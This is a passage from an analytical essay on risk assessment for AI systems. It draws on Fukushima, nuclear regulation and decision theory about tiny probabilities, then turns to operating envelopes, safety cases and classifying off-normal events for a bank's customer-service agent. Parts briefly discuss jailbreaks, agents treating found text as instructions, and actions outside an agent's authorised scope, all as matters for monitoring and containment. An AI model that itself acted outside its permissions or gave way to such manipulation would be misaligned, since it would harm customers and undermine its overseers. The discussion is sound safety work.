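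The flood scenario had therefore been identified, since TEPCO had calculated something very like it three years earlier. The standard estimates were wrong mainly because they all assumed that no tsunami would start in the part of the ocean trench facing the plant. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the argument was flawed. In 2009 TEPCO used better data, which raised the estimate by 0.4 metres, but it kept the same assumption.

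The historical record could not support that assumption. According to a technical volume of the IAEA report, the earthquake records used for the site went back about 400 years. By the rule of three, 400 years without a giant earthquake is compatible with a rate as high as one every 130 years or so. Designers usually wanted protection against events that happen once in 10,000 years, and showing by counting alone that an event is rarer than that would take about 30,000 years of records. The IAEA says analysts should make up for short records by looking at similar places. Comparable parts of the Pacific rim had already had giant earthquakes, of magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960 and 9.2 in Alaska in 1964.

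TEPCO set the scenario aside as unproven, not because its frequency fell below a numerical cutoff. TEPCO had been trying out a new method in 2006 and did not treat the result as the real frequency. That result was at or above the 10⁻⁶ per year that the U.S. Department of Energy uses for aircraft crashes, so a cutoff at that level would have kept a large tsunami in the analysis. Setting the scenario aside had the same effect as a cutoff but gave outsiders no number to challenge. Paté-Cornell argues that a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit.

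One part of the disaster does seem to have been unidentified. The earthquake produced waves from several places along the fault, and some reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other. The IAEA says nobody had recognised this possibility beforehand. This reinforcement helps explain why the tsunami was higher in front of the reactors than even the 2008 trial had predicted.

TEPCO had conflicting evidence, although the trial that came closest is easy to pick out in hindsight. Another of its trials, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres and no flooding of the main buildings. But TEPCO could have acted before the experts agreed on the true frequency, because watertight rooms for the emergency generators, or a few generators on higher ground, would have been useful under any of the higher estimates.

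## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored, and what can replace a fixed cutoff

TEPCO could have moved its generators uphill without knowing how often giant tsunamis occur. Few precautions protect against so many scenarios at once, so assessors usually have to choose which ones to study. Engineers and philosophers have defended leaving out the least likely.

### The case for a cutoff

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith defines a "de minimis" risk as one so small that people may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. His example is the chance of causing a fatal accident on a short, familiar drive. He accepts that such an accident is possible but considers the risk too small to affect whether he goes.

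Assessors also have limited time. If a company has time to study only 50 scenarios, each meteorite strike it includes takes the place of a likelier scenario, such as an engineer approving a faulty change. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* reports that an NRC advisory committee raised a similar concern in 2007, warning that rules covering very low radiation doses might draw attention away from accidents that matter more to public health. The committee was discussing small harms rather than small probabilities, but studying either takes up assessors' limited time.

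Assessors therefore need a rule for when to stop, but it need not depend only on probability, since some very large harms take only a few minutes to rule out.

The philosophical argument concerns expected utility theory, under which people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a well-known problem for this theory, Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days if you hand over a little money. If you think there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that he is telling the truth, your expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so under the theory you should pay. Assigning a lower probability does not solve the problem, because he can promise more days.

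Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero in 1714, and two philosophers have defended versions of this more recently. Nicholas Smith thinks people are permitted to ignore such probabilities but not required to. On his view, two assessors with the same evidence could both be reasonable even if only one of them dropped a very unlikely scenario. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should ignore very small probabilities, however much is at stake.

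Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks the right threshold varies from person to person, within reason.

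These numbers give little support to the cutoffs engineers use. If the coding agent's company applied Buffon's threshold to each task, it would ignore a failure that happened up to 200 times a year. Monton's threshold is 2 billion times smaller than the 10⁻⁶ that the U.S. Department of Energy uses for aircraft crashes, although his applies to a possible outcome of a decision and the department's to a year of operation. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Pascal's mugging, which is a good reason to ignore a stranger's unsupported promise, is a poor one for ignoring a reactor accident with a known mechanism and a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year.

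### Small risks that add up

The philosopher Pruss (2022) thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is what happens when someone faces them repeatedly over the long run. Kosonen gives an example with many people instead of many occasions. Someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, and the crowd of 18,000 enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting each person. Under Buffon's threshold, each person may ignore the risk, so the shot seems good for everyone, but there is a 90% chance that it hits somebody.

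The same reasoning can lead people to neglect safeguards. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If all of them are used, one will probably succeed. But if every operator ignores their own system's tiny chance, none will be used. The operators could consider the group's chance of success instead, but what each should do would then depend on how many others there are, even if the others are far away. Kosonen counts this as a drawback, but it seems more like an advantage for a regulator who oversees 1,000 AI deployments, because the regulator cares about the total risk.

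Assessors should therefore apply any cutoff to the combined probability across all the people and occasions it covers. The objection about repetition does not rule out a cutoff on that total. For example, if the probability that any company's agent causes a particular disaster this century is 10⁻¹⁵, that figure already accounts for repetition and is still tiny.

Treating a risk as zero also makes free precautions look worthless. If moving a backup disk to another building costs nothing and prevents an accident with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the company should move it. Kosonen cites Yoaav Isaacs among the philosophers who have discussed such problems. One repair is to use tiny probabilities only to break ties. This would justify moving the disk for free, but not spending even $1 to move it.

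### A cutoff on the whole list

The assessment left out the 50 chemical tanks because the assessors listed them separately. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which someone will live for an extra period chosen at random between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes would ignore all of them.

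Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, "tail discounting". Assessors sort the outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the two ends, except to break ties. An outcome belongs to the bad end if the probability of an outcome at least that bad is below the threshold. The probability that at least one tank bursts in a year is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ keeps the tanks in the assessment no matter how the assessors list them. In practice, assessors would apply the cutoff to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve instead of to each scenario.

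However, the ignored outcomes can involve any amount of harm. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore an unlikely state of the world become indifferent between a bad outcome in that state and a much worse one. Pruss suggests trimming extreme outcomes instead of dropping them, so that anything worse than a certain limit counts as being at the limit. If the limit were 1,000 deaths, an accident that killed a million people would count as 1,000 deaths. This is better than counting it as zero, but an accident that killed a billion would also count as 1,000.

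Any fixed threshold also creates an arbitrary boundary. In an example from Pruss (2023), an offer gives you a penny with a probability just above the threshold and a year of torture with a probability just below it (say, 1.1 and 0.9 in a million for a threshold of one in a million). Someone who ignores probabilities below the threshold would count only the penny, and so should accept the offer. An assessor could make the same mistake by counting an unlikely benefit of an AI system while ignoring a slightly less likely disaster.

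### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas also show that giving up cutoffs creates a problem. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

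Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Under a "timid" theory, it is sometimes right to reject an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny decrease in its probability. Under a "reckless" theory, it is right to give up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

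The argument also applies to harms. An assessor who ignores everything below 10⁻⁶ is timid, because they would prefer a 0.99-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths to a 1.01-in-a-million chance of ten deaths. One could defend this preference by saying that additional harm eventually stops mattering, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering become less bad as they accumulate. An assessor with no cutoff risks being reckless, and could accept certain harm to many people to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of something worse.

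Recklessness is less of a problem if the possible harm is limited. At a frequency of 10⁻²⁰ per year, even an event that killed all 8 billion people would add fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ expected deaths a year. This does not help assessors who also count the people who might live in the distant future, since there could be enormously many of them. For both groups, the paradox makes it hard to defend a cutoff that ignores the size of the harm, but it does not determine which rule they should use instead.

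### A cutoff that falls as harm rises

A frequency-consequence curve sets a lower cutoff for scenarios that would do more harm. The assessor estimates the harm, finds the cutoff for harm of that size, and drops the scenario only if its frequency is lower. A simple version divides a constant by the number of deaths, N:

cutoff = 10⁻⁵ / N per year

The constant is only an example. The table compares this curve with a fixed cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year and gives the maximum number of expected deaths per year that an assessment could miss by dropping one scenario.

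| Deaths if the scenario happens | Hidden by the fixed cutoff | Falling cutoff per year | Hidden by the falling cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 |

Compared with a fixed cutoff, the falling cutoff excludes more accidents that would kill fewer than 10 people, so it can save work on small scenarios while keeping large ones. The Department of Energy's advice to consider very harmful accidents down to 10⁻⁷ is a rough version of the falling cutoff, with two levels.

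The main drawback is that analysts have to estimate a scenario's harm before they can drop it, although the nearest power of ten is usually enough. The method works badly for very large harms, because nobody can test an AI system thoroughly enough to support a frequency estimate of 10⁻¹¹ per year. Analysts who acknowledge their uncertainty would have to keep nearly all such scenarios.

The curve can also fail if assessors divide one danger into many scenarios. If they drop 1,000 scenarios that each account for 0.00001 expected deaths a year, they leave out 0.01 expected deaths a year in total. The NRC's advisory committee supported frequency-consequence curves but thought that a curve for individual accident sequences might not be enough for licensing. Nourbakhsh reports that the committee thought a curve that adds up all the sequences would be a better way to limit risk.

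### The worst credible case

A bounding analysis considers harm before frequency. For the coding agent, the assessor would list everything the agent can read, change or send, then assume that the monitor and the reviewing engineer both fail and that the agent does the most damage its access permits. If the company could tolerate that damage, it would not need to estimate how often lesser damage would occur. For example, if the agent can reach only a test database of invented customers, the engineers might lose a day's work at worst.

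The analysis is less useful when the worst case is intolerable. If the agent can reach every live database, the worst case might bankrupt the company, and the company would still have to decide which precautions to buy first. Focusing on the worst case can also hide a smaller but much more frequent danger, as it did in the draft assessment for Los Alamos.

The word "credible" can also reintroduce a cutoff. The NRC still uses a "maximum credible accident" to judge whether a site is suitable for a reactor, and assumes that in this accident much of the core melts and releases radioactive material into the containment. Nourbakhsh says people have interpreted "credible" to mean a frequency above 10⁻⁶ per year. An assessor who uses the word should therefore say what it excludes.

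### Just past the limit

Assessors can also check whether slightly exceeding a limit causes a sudden jump in harm, which the IAEA calls a "cliff edge effect". They exceed each limit in the baseline by increasing amounts and work out the consequences each time. Suppose the coding agent's company keeps its backups for seven days. If engineers notice a deletion on the second day instead of the first, they lose some work, but if they notice on the eighth day, they can no longer recover the data. The company could fix this by keeping backups for longer, without knowing how often engineers take eight days to notice.

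The result depends on how far beyond the estimate the assessors test. Adding 50% to TEPCO's 2009 tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi would have given about 9.2 metres, below the main buildings at 10 metres. Doubling it would have shown that the buildings could flood. The IAEA has since strengthened its requirements for designs to withstand natural hazards more severe than the site evaluation predicts.

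This check takes little effort, but it works best for quantities such as water height or time. An AI model may behave differently because a user rewords an instruction, and there is no obvious way to make an instruction 10% more unusual. Assessors can try many variations, but they cannot be sure that the dangerous one is among them.

### Practical elimination

Since 2012, the IAEA's design requirements have included "design extension conditions", which are selected accidents beyond the design basis that designers must prepare for. The IAEA wrote this text before the Fukushima accident. An AI company could similarly prepare for a few severe scenarios that its ordinary safeguards cannot control. For example, it might build and regularly test a way to cut off all of an agent's access at once. Such preparations cost money, and somebody still has to choose the scenarios.

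For a few outcomes, preparation is not enough. The IAEA requires designers to "practically eliminate" accident sequences that could lead to a large release of radioactive material, or to a release too early for emergency measures to be taken in time. They can do this by showing that a sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

The second option still relies on a judgment about probability, but unlike with an ordinary cutoff, designers start with a harm they have decided is unacceptable, so they can't drop the scenario without noticing how bad it is. They also need strong evidence to drop it. A low median probability estimate with a wide range of uncertainty should not be enough. The method takes a lot of work, so it suits only a short list of outcomes. It also leaves room for disagreement, and the IAEA acknowledges that people do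 not always interpret its new requirements the same way.

### Reporting what the cutoff removed

An assessor who keeps a fixed cutoff can at least estimate the total risk from the scenarios it excludes. For each one, they record cautious estimates of its frequency and the loss it would cause, and multiply the two. They then add up the results across scenarios.

Suppose the coding agent's company drops 301 scenarios, each with a frequency of at most 10⁻⁵ per year. For 300 of them, the loss would be at most $1 million each, so together they contribute up to 300 × 10⁻⁵ × $1 million, or $3,000 a year. The last is a leak of every customer's data, which could cost $2 billion. It contributes up to $20,000 a year, about 87% of the $23,000 total. If the scenarios the company kept have an expected loss of $50,000 a year, $23,000 is too much to leave out. Putting the leak back into the analysis would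 reduce the omitted loss to at most $3,000 a year.

This takes more work than a plain cutoff, but much less than a full analysis of 301 scenarios. The company should report the worst dropped scenario along with the total. The estimate still leaves out any scenario nobody has listed.

### Are guarantees available for AI?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet and her co-authors, proposes combining some of these methods. It compares the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors and finds that each guards against unacceptable events with deterministic guarantees, which do not depend on estimated probabilities, and assesses the remaining risks probabilistically. The paper argues that AI governance should do the same. Under its proposal, developers would model scenarios and update them regularly, independent experts would audit the results,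 and regulators would compare the estimated risk with limits set in advance.

This division seems sensible, because it removes the need for a probability where probabilities are least reliable. However, Touzet and her co-authors say that the opacity of current AI systems is an obstacle to strong safety guarantees. Engineers design an aircraft from parts whose functions they understand, whereas AI developers use data and computing power to adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Nobody has a complete account of how the resulting model works. Methods for examining its inner workings are still limited, and it may behave differently outside the laboratory. Touzet and her co-authors therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

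A company can sometimes get a stronger guarantee from the system's surroundings than from the model, for example by keeping a backup on a disconnected disk. Software restrictions are weaker, because they may contain mistakes or an employee may change them, but engineers can at least inspect them. Neither helps if the harm comes from something the system must be able to do. A medical chatbot must be able to give patients advice, so its developer cannot prevent dangerous advice by disconnecting the chatbot from its users.

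## Describing normal operation for an AI deployment

A company can state the conditions under which it expects its AI system to be safe, even though nobody can yet guarantee how an AI model will behave in every situation. These conditions make up the system's operating envelope and cover its users, inputs, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. The envelope supplies most of the system's as-planned scenario, S₀, much as operating limits do for a reactor.

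### From roads to language models

The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call the envelope an "operational design domain". A car's domain might include motorways in dry weather at up to 100 km/h and leave out snow and city streets. No company can test a car on every road in every condition. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers instead declare a domain, list what the car must be able to do within it, and sample driving scenarios from it. The domain also determines when the car should stop driving itself. If thick fog comes down, the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over.

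In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending this idea to AI systems in general. She argues that the source and consequences of a harm depend on where people use a system. A general-purpose model has so many uses, each with its own risks, that assessing the model without a stated envelope is "intractable". Each intended use should therefore have its own risk assessment. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

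One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. It may miss cancers on darker skin, but an assessor would notice this hazard only after asking who the patients are. The same gap in the data would matter much less in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

Khlaaf's envelope has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Assessors combine these categories and ask what hazards each combination could create. The categories help assessors find hazards, but some of them don't set limits on normal operation. A clinic can't use race as a boundary the way a carmaker can exclude snow. An assessor who uses the list still has to write down what the system may do and under what conditions.

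Khlaaf also warns against treating "the system does what we intended" as proof of safety. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from this could forbid the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause crashes, so the envelope needs both.

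### What the description should fix

Suppose a bank deploys an AI agent to help its customers. The table gives possible entries for six parts of its baseline.

| Dimension | Entry for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Users | Adult account holders who have logged in, including people who are upset or confused |
| Tasks | Answer questions about the customer's own accounts, block lost cards, propose refunds of fees up to $50 |
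| Autonomy | Blocks cards without approval; cannot pay refunds |
| Safeguards | A filter stops replies that contain another customer's data; if the filter fails, the agent goes offline |
| Volume | Up to 40,000 conversations a day |
| Surrounding systems | A named version of the vendor's model, the account database and the refund system |

Volume is easy to forget, and none of Khlaaf's categories covers it. If the bank later offers the agent to ten times as many customers, it should expect about ten times as many failures, even though the agent is the same.

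The description should include the model version because the bank may not control which version it uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors can change a model without telling the companies that use it. The bank could treat any new version as outside the envelope until it repeats its tests.

Three more dimensions are inputs, permissions and human oversight. Companies can easily fill these in with phrases that sound reasonable but rule nothing out.

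| Dimension | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Customer messages" | Typed messages in English or Spanish and the customer's own account records; no attachments or web pages; staff handle other languages |
| Tools and permissions | "Access to account systems as needed" | The agent's credentials let it read the logged-in customer's records, block that customer's cards and submit a refund proposal; they do not let it unblock cards, change addresses or move money |
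| Human oversight | "A human is in the loop" | An employee who can see the account history approves or rejects each refund, at no more than 30 an hour; the bank plants 50 wrongful refunds a month, and staff must catch at least 45 |

A vague description of a system's inputs can lead testers to miss a fault that a more precise one would make obvious. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an AI agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a rule for converting names dropped the accents and other marks used in Vietnamese. Listing the inputs as "Vietnamese names, with and without diacritics", rather than "customer names", would give testers a reason to try names with these marks.

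A description of normal operation should state the permissions that the software gives the agent, since these may differ from the bank's policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) gives the example of an agent that company policy allows only to read data but whose credentials also let it write. It recommends recording the conflict and then testing what the agent can actually do.

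Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach to oversight. Their autonomy scale has five tiers, based on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue. In one tier, a person approves every important action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the log shows that reviewers approve everything almost instantly, they would put the agent in the more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. This seems right, because an approval given without thought is unlikely to stop a mistake.

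### Three formal versions of the envelope

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies relevant to safety cases for AI and found that most claims were conditional. One kind, the "envelope-constrained claim", is that the system is safe while it stays within validated limits and moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them. It might stop, offer a reduced service or hand over to a person.

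Such a claim needs evidence that the system is safe inside the envelope and that it can detect when it is outside. The bank could test its agent on thousands of conversations in English and Spanish and still not know whether it detects a customer's switch to Polish. Lee and colleagues report that no more than about 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring during operation. Without monitoring, people may not know when a claim has stopped applying.

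Lee and colleagues also describe claims that depend on limiting what a system can do. A tool-limited claim might be that an agent can run only approved tools, and an access-limited claim might be that it cannot connect to the internet. Engineers can check such claims by inspecting the software and trying to bypass the restrictions, which is usually easier than showing that an agent recognises an unfamiliar situation.

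Tuan and Sanyal write the envelope of an agent as a tuple, or ordered list, of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial technology company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Permitted actions | Flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report, escalate; not approve loans or make trades |
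| Σ | Subject areas | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
| Φ | Properties that must always hold | Never tell people that the company has reported them as suspicious |
| Γ | Regulations | The relevant US financial rules |
| Λ | Autonomy level, from 0 to 3 | Level 2: act alone within the limits and escalate when uncertain |

The agent stays within its envelope only if every step satisfies the permissions, subject areas, properties and regulations. Before launch, a program generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations, and an AI model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests can launch, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes fewer cannot launch. After launch, a proposed monitor would check each event against the required properties and could pause the agent,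 undo an action or alert someone.

The pass rate is a weak point because it treats all failures alike. In 1,000 tests, the agent could warn 50 suspects about reports and still pass, although under Φ it must never do this. Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by setting pass-or-fail conditions that an agent must meet regardless of its average.

The tests may also miss much of the envelope. Tuan and Sanyal want them to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their pilot study, the scenarios their method generated covered about 48% of a checklist of 125 requirements. This was significantly better than the 33% covered by a method based on imagined user types, but not significantly better than asking a model to write tests for a given role and industry.

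*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks into layers. Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds. The example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, check on them and bring water if needed.

The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. This layer would reject a plan to enter a room during a rest period. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot is inside its domain. This layer blocks a visit to Room 15 if the room is closed for a medical procedure, and lowers the speed limit if a corridor is dim. The functional layer controls the robot as it moves and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

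Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Even a perfect review of the plan cannot detect a person who steps into the corridor ten minutes later.

Each guarantee holds only with some probability. The chance that at least one fails cannot be greater than the sum of the three separate chances of failure, which gives a lower bound on safety:

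P(safe) ≥ p(user) + p(operational) + p(functional) − 2

If each of the three guarantees holds on 99% of errands, the robot is safe on at least 97% of them, whether or not the failures are independent. At 200 errands a day, that bound still allows an average of six unsafe ones. The home would also need good estimates of the three probabilities, which are hard to get. Each step an AI agent takes depends on earlier ones, so statistical methods for independent trials do not apply. The home would also have to estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changed.

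The schemes check different things and respond differently when something goes wrong.

| Scheme | Subject of the check | Timing | Response outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope-constrained claim | Whether the system is within its validated limits | During operation, after testing has established the limits | Stop, reduce the service or hand over to a person |
| Five-part agent envelope | Actions, subject areas, required properties and regulations | In simulation before launch; a proposed monitor afterwards | Block the launch; later pause, undo or escalate |
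| Layered guarantees | The plan, then the surroundings, then the movement | Before observing, before acting and while acting | Block or revise the plan, reduce autonomy, hand over to a person or stop safely |

Under a strict assume-guarantee scheme, a guarantee lapses completely once its assumption is false. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer it to weaken in proportion to how far the assumption is from being true. This is possible for quantities such as speed, but nobody has a good way to measure how much two instructions differ in meaning.

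The five-part envelope is the most useful of the three for writing a baseline because each entry suggests a test. It has no entry for users, volume or surrounding systems, so the bank would have to add them. The layered scheme is a reminder that a plan can be within the envelope when the agent makes it but outside it by the time the agent acts.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A company could make its system look safe by defining normal operation very narrowly and blaming users for everything outside that definition. Two concepts in the European Union's AI Act (2024) make this harder.

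Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. If the supplier of the bank's agent advertised it with the slogan "Ask it anything about money", it would be hard to argue that investment questions were outside its intended purpose.

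"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that does not fit the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. A customer might ask the bank's agent which shares to buy, or ask about an elderly parent's account while logged in to their own. Another customer's AI assistant might send the agent hundreds of messages in a minute.

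Article 9 of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. High-risk systems include those that assess whether people are creditworthy. The bank's agent might not be high-risk, but intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse are useful concepts for any baseline.

Foreseeable uses widen the baseline beyond what the developer wants people to do. A bank may not want customers to ask its AI agent investment questions, but it knows that they will, so it has to decide how the agent should respond. It could add this line to its description of normal operation: "The agent declines to recommend investments and offers an appointment with an adviser". Investment questions are still outside the intended purpose, but declining them is now part of planned operation, and the bank can test whether the agent does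 so. Forbidding these questions in the terms of use would not make them less foreseeable.

The Act does not give a probability at which misuse becomes "reasonably foreseeable", so companies and regulators may disagree, as nuclear analysts do about "credible" accidents. Records of real use can settle some of these disagreements. If they show that 2% of the agent's conversations, or 800 a day, are about investments, the bank can no longer call such conversations unexpected.

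### Can a general-purpose model have an envelope?

The main objection to all this is that a general-purpose model has no bounded domain. Engineers can describe a car's domain in terms of road types, speeds and weather, and the car can measure at least some of these. No similar list covers everything a person might ask a language model. An envelope broad enough to cover every request would rule nothing out, and a much narrower one might leave out most of what makes the model useful.

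The objection is stronger for AI agents. Testers usually divide inputs into classes and try a few from each, assuming that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. Richard and colleagues explain why this assumption is weaker for agents. An agent chooses many of its own inputs by searching files or websites, and a document it finds may contain text that it treats as an instruction. The agent may gain new tools after testing. It may also remember earlier work, which changes its behaviour even though the software is the same.

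One reply is to define the limits of the deployment instead of the model. The bank needs to know only what its vendor's model does as a customer service agent with particular permissions, not everything the model could do. Hsu and colleagues likewise make their reliability claim about a deployed system rather than a product, since an agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live accounts. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support broad claims about how agentic systems behave. They think narrower claims about a specified role are possible if testing methods mature, but warn that a military domain is harder to specify than a road because an enemy is trying to disrupt it.

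Bounding each deployment works less well when there are thousands of them. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. Employees can create and change such agents quickly, and an agent may use different tools from one session to the next. Writing a baseline for each agent by hand would be slow, and many of the baselines would soon be out of date.

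For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues suggest limiting agents' permissions instead of their topics. The platform would set a maximum level of autonomy, block some kinds of action in software, and keep each session from accessing data it isn't authorized to use. These limits would apply to every agent on the platform, whatever its user asked for. If an agent cannot move money, the bank doesn't have to predict every conversation that might lead it to try.

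This is probably the best answer to the objection for harms that require an action, and it is easy to test because a single agent that gets past a limit disproves the claim. As Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, though, such limits show only that the agents are contained. They are not evidence that the agents work well. Like the medical chatbot, an agent with no permissions can still give bad advice.

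The same permission can also allow both harmless and disastrous actions. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning system that may reassign units. It could move a maintenance unit between support areas or, an hour before an attack, move the unit protecting the main force. A limit on types of action would allow both, because both are reassignments. Several agents can also do together what none may do alone. In a banking example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so the bank has to examine the permissions of the whole group.

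Some limits on topics are therefore still necessary, and somebody or something has to recognise when a conversation crosses them. If 1% of the bank's 40,000 daily conversations leave the envelope and a classifier catches 95% of these, 20 a day will go unnoticed. A better classifier would reduce this number, but to measure it the bank would have to ask people to read a random sample of conversations, because nobody has flagged the missed ones.

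Memory is easier to deal with, because the bank could erase it after each conversation and return the agent to the state in which the bank tested it. But customers would then have to explain their problems again each time they called. In some jobs, erasing the memory would defeat the purpose of the system. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea as one officer takes over from another. Resetting it at each handover would erase the information the next officer needs.

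The company that develops the underlying model may sell access to thousands of businesses and know little about how each one has set its permissions. Errors that each business rarely sees may be frequent across all of them, and a flaw in a new version could affect many businesses on the same day. No single customer's baseline would include such a widespread failure, so the developer needs its own baseline that covers all its customers together.

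## Which events are off-normal for AI systems

Once the bank has written down its agent's envelope, it still has to decide how to treat events outside it, which may warrant anything from a log entry to an emergency response. The two criteria that nuclear analysts use, intent and frequency, conflict more often for AI systems than for reactors, because a system with thousands of conversations a day will regularly do things that nobody intended.

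### Six events at the bank

The bank's agent holds up to 40,000 conversations a day. A "jailbreak" is a message written to make an AI model ignore its rules. The frequencies in the table are invented.

| Event | Part of the bank's plan? | Frequency | Suggested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Only up to a stated rate | 400 a day | Normal below that rate, off-normal above it |
| Attempted jailbreak | Yes, if the plan says how the agent should respond | 100 a day | Normal |
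| Successful jailbreak | No | One a week | Off-normal if other safeguards prevent serious harm, otherwise an accident |
| Filter outage | The outage is not, but the response is | One a month | Off-normal |
| Misconfigured permission | No | One a year | Off-normal until it leads to serious harm |
| Action outside the agent's authorised scope | No | Unknown | Off-normal if the bank's safeguards contain it, otherwise an accident |

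Wrong answers cause the sharpest disagreement. The bank doesn't intend the agent to misstate a fee, so judged by intent, every mistake is off-normal. But if 1% of conversations contain a mistake, the incident log will gain 146,000 entries a year, too many for anyone to read. Calling all mistakes normal would be worse, because the rate could double without anyone having to act. The bank can instead set a limit on the rate of mistakes, as reactor operators do for minor leaks, sample conversations to measure the rate, and decide in advance what to switch off if it exceeds the limit. Mistakes below the limit are then normal, and the harm they do to customers belongs in x₀, the harm from normal operation. The bank would need a stricter limit for mistakes about mortgage payments than for mistakes about opening hours.

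Attempted jailbreaks are also frequent, but they are easier to classify. Like questions about investments, they are foreseeable, so the baseline should state roughly how many to expect and that the agent will refuse them.

A successful jailbreak is a departure from normal operation no matter how often it happens. If one happens each week, the bank has to handle about 52 a year, so the next safeguard matters more than the exact rate. If a user talks the agent into proposing a $5,000 refund, the refund system can reject it for exceeding a $50 limit. But if the user obtains another customer's address, the harm has already occurred and the event is an accident.

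The filter outage is harder to classify because the bank has planned its response, which is to take the agent offline. But a planned response does not make an event normal, and a power cut at a reactor is off-normal even though the reactor has emergency generators. The NRC's test for dry storage is that equipment must stay fully functional in normal conditions. By that test, the definition of normal in baseline B for the coding agent was generous, because it included a 20-minute monitor outage. The company could defend its choice by treating "read-only, no monitor" as a separate operating mode and searching for accidents that start in it.

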